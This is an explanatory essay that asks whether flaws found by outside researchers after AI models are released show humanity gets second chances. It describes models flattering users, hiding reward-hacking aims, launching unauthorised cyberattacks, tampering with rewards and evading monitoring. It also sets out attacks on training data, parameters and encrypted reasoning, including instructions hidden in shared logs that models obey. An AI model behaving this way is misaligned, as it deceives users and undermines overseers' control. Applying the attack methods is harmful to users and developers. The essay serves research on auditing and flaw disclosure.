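# Do flaws found by academics after an AI model's release show that humanity gets second chances?

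## What counts as a second chance, and the argument that academic discovery provides one

Companies that develop large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each model before releasing it. University researchers and other outsiders often find faults that the company's tests missed, and the company then fixes some of them. Optimists about AI take this as a sign that humanity gets second chances, meaning that people will notice their mistakes with AI, even grave ones, in time to fix them. Pessimists reply that this record includes only mistakes people could recover from.

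In this debate, a second chance is an opportunity to correct a mistake after people have noticed it and while they can still respond. The opposite is a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Critical tries also occur outside AI and need not be alarming. The first crewed flight of a new spacecraft is a critical try for the people on board, and engineers make the risk acceptable by first flying the craft without a crew. How much a critical try should worry people depends on the odds of failure and how much they can learn from safer attempts.

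In arguments about AI, the phrase usually refers to the first time that an AI system, or a group of them, holds a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. From then on, human safety depends on the system not trying, and people may not know they have reached that point. The underlying fear is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

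Most of the flaws that researchers report are less dramatic than that. Here, a flaw is a behaviour or weakness of a model that its developer did not intend and that could cause harm. Examples include a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, or explaining how to make a weapon when the request is cleverly worded. A chatbot can have either flaw without pursuing any aim of its own.

The form of release determines what outsiders can find and what a developer can undo. Many models start in internal deployment, where the developer uses the model inside the company, and may or may not be released publicly later. Under limited access, the developer chooses who can use the model. A public API (application programming interface) lets anyone who signs up send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and receive its outputs. Outsiders can probe the model's behaviour but cannot see its internals,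 and the developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download. Researchers can then examine and alter the model without permission, and the developer cannot take the release back.

### Post-release academic discovery and three cases at its edge

The optimists' evidence consists of post-release academic discoveries, meaning flaws that university or other independent researchers were the first to identify, once they could use the released model. To judge independence, we can use the categories in Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which sorts evaluations by whether the evaluators are the company's own staff (first-party), researchers under contract to it (second-party) or researchers with no contractual relationship to it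 (third-party), with grey areas throughout. Post-release academic discovery is third-party work. "Academic" is therefore a loose term, since it can include security firms and hobbyists but excludes professors under contract to the developer.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early diagnosis that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. One of these changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It adjusted the model's standing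 instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints.

OpenAI got a second chance to fix this flaw and used it. Users and the company's own staff noticed the behaviour, so it was not an academic discovery. It was not wholly a discovery after release either, because some of OpenAI's expert testers had remarked before launch that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because trial users liked the model and the results of its formal tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good. The discovery lag, the time between a flawed model's release and the first identification of the flaw, was two or three days at most. A lag that short is expected for a fault that any user can run into, so it is poor evidence about faults that take an expert to look for.

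The second chance also depended on how the model was released. OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone because it ran the model on its own computers.

A break-in at OpenAI in 2026 looks at first like a better example. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security firm, got into the company's systems with the help of Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The intrusion took place on 25 July and Hacktron announced it on 18 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. Rai reported in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that the team was taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security holes, and reached an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. OpenAI reportedly closed the holes within 14 hours of the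 report and paid $6,500.

In the episode CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), outsiders found a weakness and the company repaired it quickly, which is the pattern optimists describe. But the weakness was in forum software and the company's sign-on arrangements, and no model misbehaved. CBS News rightly presented the episode as a lesson about the vulnerability of leading AI companies. Counting it as a flaw in a model would make the optimists' record look better than it is, because ordinary software is easier to fix. An engineer who finds the faulty component can often make a root-cause fix, which removes the cause of a flaw and therefore its variants too. Developers of AI models may have to settle for a patch, which stops one known form of the flaw but leaves its cause in place.

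The hardest case to classify is an outside investigation that a developer has agreed to. In August 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) had behaved during the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening statement of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration but excluded other questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators took no payment.

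They were financially independent, but they relied on OpenAI for access. OpenAI decided what they could examine, and most of the activity came from an internal model that outsiders could not have tested on their own. The incident had also come to light before they arrived. Their work therefore falls outside the definition of post-release academic discovery. So does testing by invitation before release, such as the evaluation of GPT-5 in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), in which METR detected many cases of the model cheating. Such findings help show whether a developer can learn from outsiders without releasing a model to the public, but a company can withdraw an invitation more easily than it can stop thousands of strangers from testing a public product.

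### The argument in five premises

The optimists' reasoning from academic discovery to second chances runs as follows.

1. (Discovery) Outsiders reliably find flaws in AI models after release.
2. (Repair) Developers then repair those flaws.
3. (Preview) Flaws that could end in catastrophe would first appear in similar forms that people survive.
4. (Access) Outsiders will have access to the flawed system before it does irreversible harm.
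5. (Exposure) The system will show its flaw when outsiders study it.

So people can correct the mistakes with AI that matter.

The record of academic discovery bears directly only on the discovery and repair premises, because it covers models that people have already released, used and survived. The remaining premises extend the lesson to systems able to cause a catastrophe. The preview premise in particular depends on transfer, meaning how far lessons from weaker, survivable systems hold for these stronger ones.

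Modest doubts about each premise add up. Someone who thought each of the five premises was 90 per cent likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance that all five are true at 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are probably not independent. A developer that gives outsiders early access is also more likely to fix the flaws they find. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument failed, for instance because a developer's own staff caught every serious mistake. Some premises also matter less if others hold. If weak systems reliably reveal the flaws that strong ones will have, it matters less whether outsiders ever get to study the strong ones.

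### Who holds which premise

No single author appears to have published the whole argument. The version above combines claims that different optimists make for different purposes, and few of them give academics the central role.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, comes nearest to this argument. It defends "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. OpenAI wrote that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This is very close to the preview premise. In OpenAI's version of discovery and repair, real-world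 use reveals threats and guides research on the next generation of safeguards.

The same statement contains large qualifications. OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and it listed "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes of failures. It also foresaw models too risky for ordinary release, which it might limit to secure settings or trusted users, or withhold entirely while releasing tools the AI had developed. Most academics would then have no access to the models that matter most to the argument. In OpenAI's account, outsiders serve as peer reviewers and testers, but OpenAI itself does most of the learning from deployment.

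Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the statement soon after it appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, and that it rewrites the company's history of caution. His complaint is about the burden of proof, because a firm that expects to learn from its mistakes has less reason to hold a model back.

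OpenAI repeated the case for iterative deployment in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on them, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI's account is accurate, this was a real second chance. But the episode involved no public release, and OpenAI credited no outside researcher with the discovery, so it supports the optimists' conclusion that humanity gets second chances but not their argument that academic discovery provides them.

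Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than OpenAI on the premises about dangerous systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they base the preview premise on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that nobody hands consequential decisions to a system until it has proved reliable "in less critical contexts". Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

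Narayanan and Kapoor also respond directly to the exposure premise. The worry is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and turns harmful once it has enough power. They accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and they treat it as an important but "mere engineering problem". They argue that advances in AI also improve the detection of deception, that defenders can examine a system's internals, and that many safeguards sit outside the model. They say less about access. They expect AI to spread over decades, which would leave time for outside study, and they call for legal protection for researchers, but slow adoption alone does not give researchers access. It also helps less when the danger arises inside the developer, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said of the world's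 readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

The two authors disagree with the argument about repair, however. They describe attempts to train models to refuse harmful requests as extremely brittle, think the limitation is inherent, and want the main defences against misuse placed elsewhere, in email filters or in the screening of orders for dangerous materials. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they used computer security as a precedent, arguing that society coped with internet worms through bug bounties, automated testing and better patching, without restricting access to computers. They conceded that attackers had the advantage for a while and that teenagers brought down major websites. In this kind of second chance, society adapts to a flawed technology, and the developer need not fix the model.

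Advocates of open models rely on the discovery premise. TIME reported in July 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expected open-source AI to deal better with unintentional harm than closed AI, because transparent systems are easier to scrutinize and improve. Open weights also satisfy the access premise, since no company can refuse a researcher who already has a copy. But they make repair harder, because Meta can publish a corrected model without being able to correct or recall the copies people have downloaded.

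Zuckerberg's own position has since moved. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he had come to see the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as a reason for restraint. In August 2026 he said that Meta would resume releasing some open models, and according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) the danger he stressed was one entity having too much control. That argument is about power and has little to do with finding flaws. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, replied in Fortune (2026) by pointing to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asking why anyone expected to control something far more capable. Optimists see survivable failures of this sort as practice for correcting worse ones, while Aguirre sees them as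 a sign that people will lose control of AI.

### Where the pessimists object

The discovery and repair premises are largely matters of record, so the cases can largely settle them. Pessimists mainly dispute the other premises. Against the preview premise, they say that the flaws academics found were low-stakes and reveal little about flaws in a system able to cause a catastrophe. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence allows only one try is a reply of this kind. Against the access premise, they say that finding the flaws took a public release, which for a dangerous enough model could itself be the irreversible step. Against the exposure premise, they say that a catastrophically misaligned system might act before outsiders could study it, or behave well while they were watching.

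## Four flaws that outside researchers found after release

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI model have no standard way to report it, so dated records of discovery and repair are scarce. According to *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, people tend either to email the developer and hear nothing more or to post the flaw on social media, and neither ensures a repair. Four discoveries are better documented. They are well-known successes, so they cannot show how often outsiders miss a flaw, but they show how long discovery took and what the developers did about it.

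### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and opened gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the chatbot, to developers through its API on 1 March 2023. Models of this kind learn from huge collections of text and memorise some passages word for word. If those passages contain personal details, a stranger may be able to extract them.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first tested ChatGPT with methods that had extracted memorised text from other models. They got almost nothing, which made ChatGPT appear about 50 times more private than any earlier model. On 11 July 2023 they found a way to make it stop answering like a chatbot and output memorised text instead, using only the access that any paying customer had.

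Seven of the paper's ten authors listed Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an affiliation, some of them alongside a university. The other three came from Cornell, UC Berkeley, and ETH Zurich. Employees of a direct competitor to OpenAI therefore did much of the work of finding this flaw.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so to prove that the output was memorised, the researchers merged several public training sets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched it for exact matches. For the open models in the same study, they counted a match only if it ran to at least 50 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. They had chosen that length by checking new articles for chance overlaps with older text. Apart from quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

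Researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT's training data. That count is a minimum, because they could confirm only passages that also appeared in their own collection. They estimated that further queries could yield over ten times as many. Under their attack, the model emitted training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

They also tested nine open models with public training data. Memorised text made up roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of those models' output, and larger models generally leaked more. ChatGPT was therefore not unusual in having memorised its training data. The training that turned it into an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

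In early August 2023 several independent researchers came across the behaviour that the attack exploited, but they did not realise that the strange output was training data. Nasr and colleagues had also missed this at first, and recognised it only by comparing the output with nine terabytes of data.

The team told OpenAI on 30 August, 50 days after discovering the attack, and published on 28 November, after the 90-day wait customary in computer security. Before publishing, they also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they studied. They believed the attack worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo and was safe to describe by the time they published.

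OpenAI's visible response was narrow. In December 2023 the technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to answer requests like the researchers' with a warning about its terms of service. The warning is only a patch, because the model still holds the memorised text.

### Part of a commercial model's parameters, 2024

OpenAI had offered ada and babbage, two of the smaller GPT-3 models, since 2020, and gpt-3.5-turbo since March 2023. It kept the models' parameters and sizes secret.

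Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of that information through the ordinary public interface. They targeted the embedding projection layer, the model's last step, which converts its internal state into a score for each possible next token. They recovered the whole layer for ada and babbage for under $20. The result was exact "up to symmetries", meaning that it could differ from the original by a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

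The layer also revealed the model's hidden dimension, which is how many numbers make up its internal state at each step and is a good clue to its overall size. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The team also found the exact figure for gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's full layer would cost less than $2,000.

Nobody could have used these results to run a copy of ChatGPT, because a single layer is a small part of a model. The finding mattered as a precedent. Carlini and colleagues described the attack as the first to extract precise, nontrivial information of this kind from a commercial model, and they discussed how later work might extend it.

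This team was even less independent of industry than the one behind the ChatGPT discovery. Nine of its 14 authors were at Google DeepMind, and the rest came from ETH Zurich, the University of Washington, McGill University and OpenAI. OpenAI approved the extraction of its models' parameters beforehand and helped confirm the results. The researchers also attacked PaLM-2, so the Google staff among them were testing their own employer's model. In Longpre and Appel's terms, the work falls somewhere between first-party and third-party evaluation.

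The researchers told the affected companies about the weakness before publishing on 11 March 2024. The exact date of that notice is not public, nor is the date they first found the weakness. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, which made the attack harder, but the researchers did not claim that the changes made it impossible.

### Emergent misalignment, 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In August it began letting customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This flaw appeared only after fine-tuning, so people using the standard chatbot would not have encountered it.

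Jan Betley and seven colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They worked at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, and at several universities and research institutes, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. None worked for a company that develops leading models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service and ran the same experiment on open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba.

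The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and others contained harmful advice.

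The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team had selected, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The lower rate better indicates how the model would behave on an arbitrary question, because the team's selection of the eight favoured questions that brought out the effect. The effect appeared in several models and was strongest in GPT-4o and the Qwen model, but even the affected models behaved normally much of the time.

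In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce misaligned answers to the selected questions. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. That code was as dangerous as in the main experiment, so the assistant's apparent intent made the difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), by a later team, credits Betley and colleagues with the discovery and this control, and builds its own experiments on that control.

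Betley and colleagues also compared their model, which was fine-tuned on insecure code, with one that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant model rarely gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model did give them, yet it still refused many harmful requests, so a loss of the ability to refuse does not explain its behaviour.

Others have since reproduced the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67 and 35.00 per cent across several models and subject areas, and harmless fine-tuning rarely had the same result. Its figures come from different training data, so they confirm that the effect exists but are of little use for judging whether it has grown.

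The paper's publication on 24 February 2025 is the earliest dated notice to OpenAI on the public record. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers responded with a study of the cause, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that other kinds of bad training data also produced the effect, as did reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training.

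The OpenAI team then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of content. Several features that had grown stronger corresponded to what the team called misaligned personas. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Artificially strengthening it made the model give more misaligned answers, and weakening it made the model give fewer. On this account, training on sneaky code makes the model more likely to play a malicious character, even in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

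Later work broadly supports the explanation but also complicates it. The 2026 data attribution team categorized the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and judged that most had no evident connection with alignment. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions rose in every model, while those for refusal, empathy and responding to a crisis fell.

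OpenAI's proposed remedy was further fine-tuning, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal behaviour. The toxic persona feature could also help to predict which models were affected. Both methods help only a developer who knows to look for the problem. The persona subspace paper also cites two published attempts to prevent the effect during training that failed, one of them as soon as the model went through its training data a second time.

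### Hidden reasoning, 2026

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold this reasoning text and show customers at most a summary, partly because rivals could use the full text to train competing models. But their APIs send customers an encrypted copy, which the customer's software returns with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. Successive models had used this design since 2025.

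Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was the first outsider to report a weakness in it, after spending a weekend on the question in May 2026. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, posted on 29 May, he showed that the companies' systems handled the encrypted text more loosely than they should. He suspected that this could expose sensitive information but could not prove it, and he told readers to keep their expectations low.

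Green had reported the weakness through the companies' bug bounty programmes before he posted. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his result, and he sent his scripts too late to change the outcome. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable but still urged both companies to fix the weakness before someone found a way to exploit it.

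Within weeks, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) built on Green's work in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* and recovered hidden reasoning from models by all three companies. They ran their tests in early July with ordinary customer access. The team was based mainly at research institutes in Tübingen, Germany, and at MATS Research, a training and research organisation for AI safety. Two of the eight authors worked for security companies, Snyk and AI Sequrity Company.

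The researchers had no original text to check against, so for 120 programming problems per model, they compared the length of the text they recovered with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. In the summary Panfilov and colleagues published through Snyk, the median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82 and 89 per cent of the recovered texts came within 5 per cent of the reported length. Matching lengths do not prove that the words match, as the researchers acknowledged, but they make it unlikely that much was missing.

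Developers often share logs of what their AI agents did, and these logs include the encrypted reasoning. The team then recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning from 6,708 public logs, and counted 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials in them. Some of the personal details belonged to invented people, because several benchmark tests give the agent a fictional identity. The researchers used a language model to label what was sensitive, so the totals depend on how it classified the items.

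In the logs of real users, researchers found 62 API keys (passwords that one program uses to reach another), 33 ordinary passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Of the 704 sensitive items in these logs, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so a developer who deleted every visible secret could still have published a hidden one.

The researchers also showed that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a harmless visible answer to a question about car theft while its hidden reasoning contained the harmful details. They found that someone could hide an instruction in a shared log, and that a model continuing the work would obey it without the user seeing anything.

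Rivals could in principle have used the recovered text to improve their own models. Raymond (2026) rightly noted in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, an article for the Japanese site ASCII, that the team had not shown that anyone could build a model this way that matched the leading ones.

The team notified the three companies in July, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, and posted the paper on 10 August. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. On 23 August, El Español's *Un grupo de expertos descifra los últimos modelos de razonamiento* (2026) also reported that nobody could reproduce them anymore. The Snyk summary described the weakness as only "largely" mitigated, through stricter checks on the encrypted text.

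According to the Italian site Assodigitale, which drew on a report in WIRED, Panfilov said that the repairs protected private data but left some reasoning recoverable, and that removing the risk entirely would mean restructuring the APIs. An Anthropic spokesman said that the company was working on short-term measures and that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys, entered Anthropic's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems. That is consistent with the findings, since the personal data came from logs that users had published themselves.

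Panfilov was right to be cautious. In August, the security firm Xint found that another feature of OpenAI's API still exposed hidden reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reported that OpenAI fixed this second route on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint published its findings three days later. OpenAI had already disclosed on 30 September that it had broken up an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, so people with worse motives than the researchers had also been trying to get it.

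### Dates and discovery lags

When the date a team first identified a flaw is not public, the table uses the publication date, so the lag shown is a maximum. For hidden reasoning, the lag runs from April 2025, when OpenAI released o4-mini, one of the oldest models tested, to Green's post. This lag is also a maximum, because the weak handling of encrypted text may have come later than the model.

| Case | Model released | Flaw identified | Developer told | Findings published | Discovery lag | Developer's response |
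|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (Nasr and colleagues) | gpt-3.5-turbo, 1 March 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 132 days | Warning on the kind of request used |
| Model parameters (Carlini and colleagues) | gpt-3.5-turbo, 1 March 2023; ada and babbage, 2020 | By March 2024 | Before publication | 11 March 2024 | At most about 12 months; under 4 years for the older models | OpenAI and Google changed their APIs |
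| Emergent misalignment (Betley and colleagues) | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024; fine-tuning from August 2024 | By February 2025 | No earlier date public | 24 February 2025 | At most about 9 months; 6 from the start of fine-tuning | Study of cause and remedy, June 2025 |
| Hidden reasoning (Green; Panfilov and colleagues) | o4-mini, April 2025, and later models | May 2026 (Green); July 2026 (full recovery) | May and July 2026 | 29 May and 10 August 2026 | At most about 13 months | Stricter checks by August 2026; second OpenAI fix on 23 October |

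The cases appear to support the optimists' discovery premise and a weaker version of their repair premise. Outsiders found all four flaws, and the developers responded to each, with measures ranging from a warning message to a study of the underlying cause. However, OpenAI and Anthropic did not act on the weakness in hidden reasoning until a second team had shown what it made possible.

The lags are much longer than the two or three days it took users and staff to notice GPT-4o's flattery. These flaws surfaced only when somebody with the right skills looked for them, and anyone else with those skills and an account could have found them first. Ordinary customer access was enough to find each flaw, which supports the optimistic view as long as such access exists.

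Industry employees took part in three of the four discoveries, and in two of those most authors worked at Google DeepMind. The exception, emergent misalignment, is also the only flaw that led a model to give malicious answers to innocent questions. In the other three, models leaked information when someone set out to extract it.

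## How reliably outside researchers find flaws

The four discoveries show that outsiders can find flaws in released models. The optimists' discovery premise is that outsiders do so reliably, which a list of successes cannot establish because it omits the flaws nobody has found. Four discoveries would be 80 per cent of the total if there were five flaws, but 10 per cent if there were 40.

The discovery lags have the same defect. If a 2023 model has a flaw that someone will first notice in 2030, that flaw has no recorded lag yet, so it can't lengthen the average.

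A list of known flaws can look complete when it isn't, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. AI agents had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for such incidents, but they missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Academics face a harder search, because Anthropic had full access to its own records and knew what kind of event it was looking for.

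### Estimating how many flaws remain

Zoologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many animals in the next catch carry marks. El Emam and Laitenberger describe how software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed and decide whether to inspect again.

Suppose two teams study the same AI model independently. Team A finds 10 flaws, Team B finds 8, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. Team A therefore found half of Team B's flaws. If Team B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws in the model, Team A found about half of those too, and since it found 10, the total is about 20:

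(10 × 8) ÷ 4 = 20

Together the teams found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 flaws, so about 6 remain. That estimate depends heavily on the overlap, as the table shows for the same two teams.

| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 | 1 |

One more shared flaw would halve the estimated number still unfound, and one fewer would double it. With lists this short, luck alone could account for a difference of that size.

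A worse problem is that Team B's flaws are a fair sample only if the team is as likely to find obscure flaws as obvious ones. Suppose the model also has 30 flaws that neither team's methods can detect. The teams still find 10 and 8, with 4 in common, and calculate a total of 20. But the true total is 50, and 36 flaws remain unfound.

The method also fails when the obscure flaws are merely difficult to find. In an example with 10 obvious flaws and 40 obscure ones, Team A has an 80 per cent chance of finding each obvious flaw and Team B has a 60 per cent chance, while each team has a 5 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, Team A again finds 10 flaws and Team B finds 8, but they now have about 4.9 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of about 16 flaws, with about 3 still to be found, but about 37 actually remain. The estimate is too low because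 both teams tend to find the same obvious flaws, and this overlap makes their search look more thorough than it was.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam note in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software does not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They improved the estimates with a correction drawn from past experience. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, another study of software inspections, recommends a model that allows some defects to be easier to detect than others, along with a formula called the jackknife estimator. For two teams, the simplest jackknife adds half of the flaws that only one team found to the total found so far, which gives 14 + 5 = 19 in the first example. Like every such correction, it extrapolates from flaws that somebody found, so it can't reveal a group of flaws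 that nobody's methods detect.

With AI models, it is also often unclear what counts as one flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects these models to make some mistakes, so a single bad output may prove nothing and a report needs statistical support. Companies also change the models they host without telling users which version they are getting, and nobody can reproduce a problem after it is fixed. Two teams may therefore be unable to tell whether they found the same flaw, or even whether they tested the same model. Some people saw ChatGPT's leaked training data without recognising it, and whether they had found the flaw depends on how finding is defined.

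### Audits of models with a planted flaw

Researchers can work around not knowing the total number of flaws by planting one themselves and asking other people to find it. They call this an auditing game. In the best-known one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an aim and hide it. The aim was reward hacking, which means exploiting weaknesses in how training is scored to get high scores. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

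Three of the four teams succeeded, which is the nearest thing to a measured success rate for human researchers. With so few teams, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a researcher studying a commercial model doesn't know whether it has a concealed aim and may well be looking for something else.

People can't replay the game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce, so Anthropic had AI agents play it instead. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

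That gain is smaller than it sounds, because four independent attempts with a 13 per cent chance each would already have a 43 per cent chance of at least one success. Either the agents shared blind spots or the combining agent had trouble recognising a correct answer among wrong ones. Anthropic also found that tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning, and customers who reach a commercial model through an API have neither. Anthropic warned that the scores might be unrepresentative because it had developed the agents on the same game.

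Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test in 2026. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered the user, and others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained every version not to admit its behaviour. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

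Using chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With its best tool, a second AI model that wrote varied passages of plain text for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how reliably outside researchers find flaws, because a researcher with ten theories about a commercial model has no answer sheet to check them against.

Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Using chat alone, the investigator noticed a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Capture-recapture fails when flaws differ this much in how easy they are to find. Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more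 than 2.1 percentage points.

One behaviour was very hard to find through ordinary questioning. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, so an outsider with no reason to claim to work there would probably miss it. Sheshadri and colleagues exposed it with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

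These scores could overstate or understate how often investigators would find flaws in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that a behaviour planted by narrow training is easier to find than one that develops diffusely during ordinary training. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it had a fixed budget. Stronger investigators now exist, but so do models that could hide a behaviour better.

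*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model that Anthropic trained in 80 environments where the company knew cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring, though nobody had scripted this behaviour. A blind audit of such a model would be closer to what outside researchers face than an audit of a model whose behaviour was scripted.

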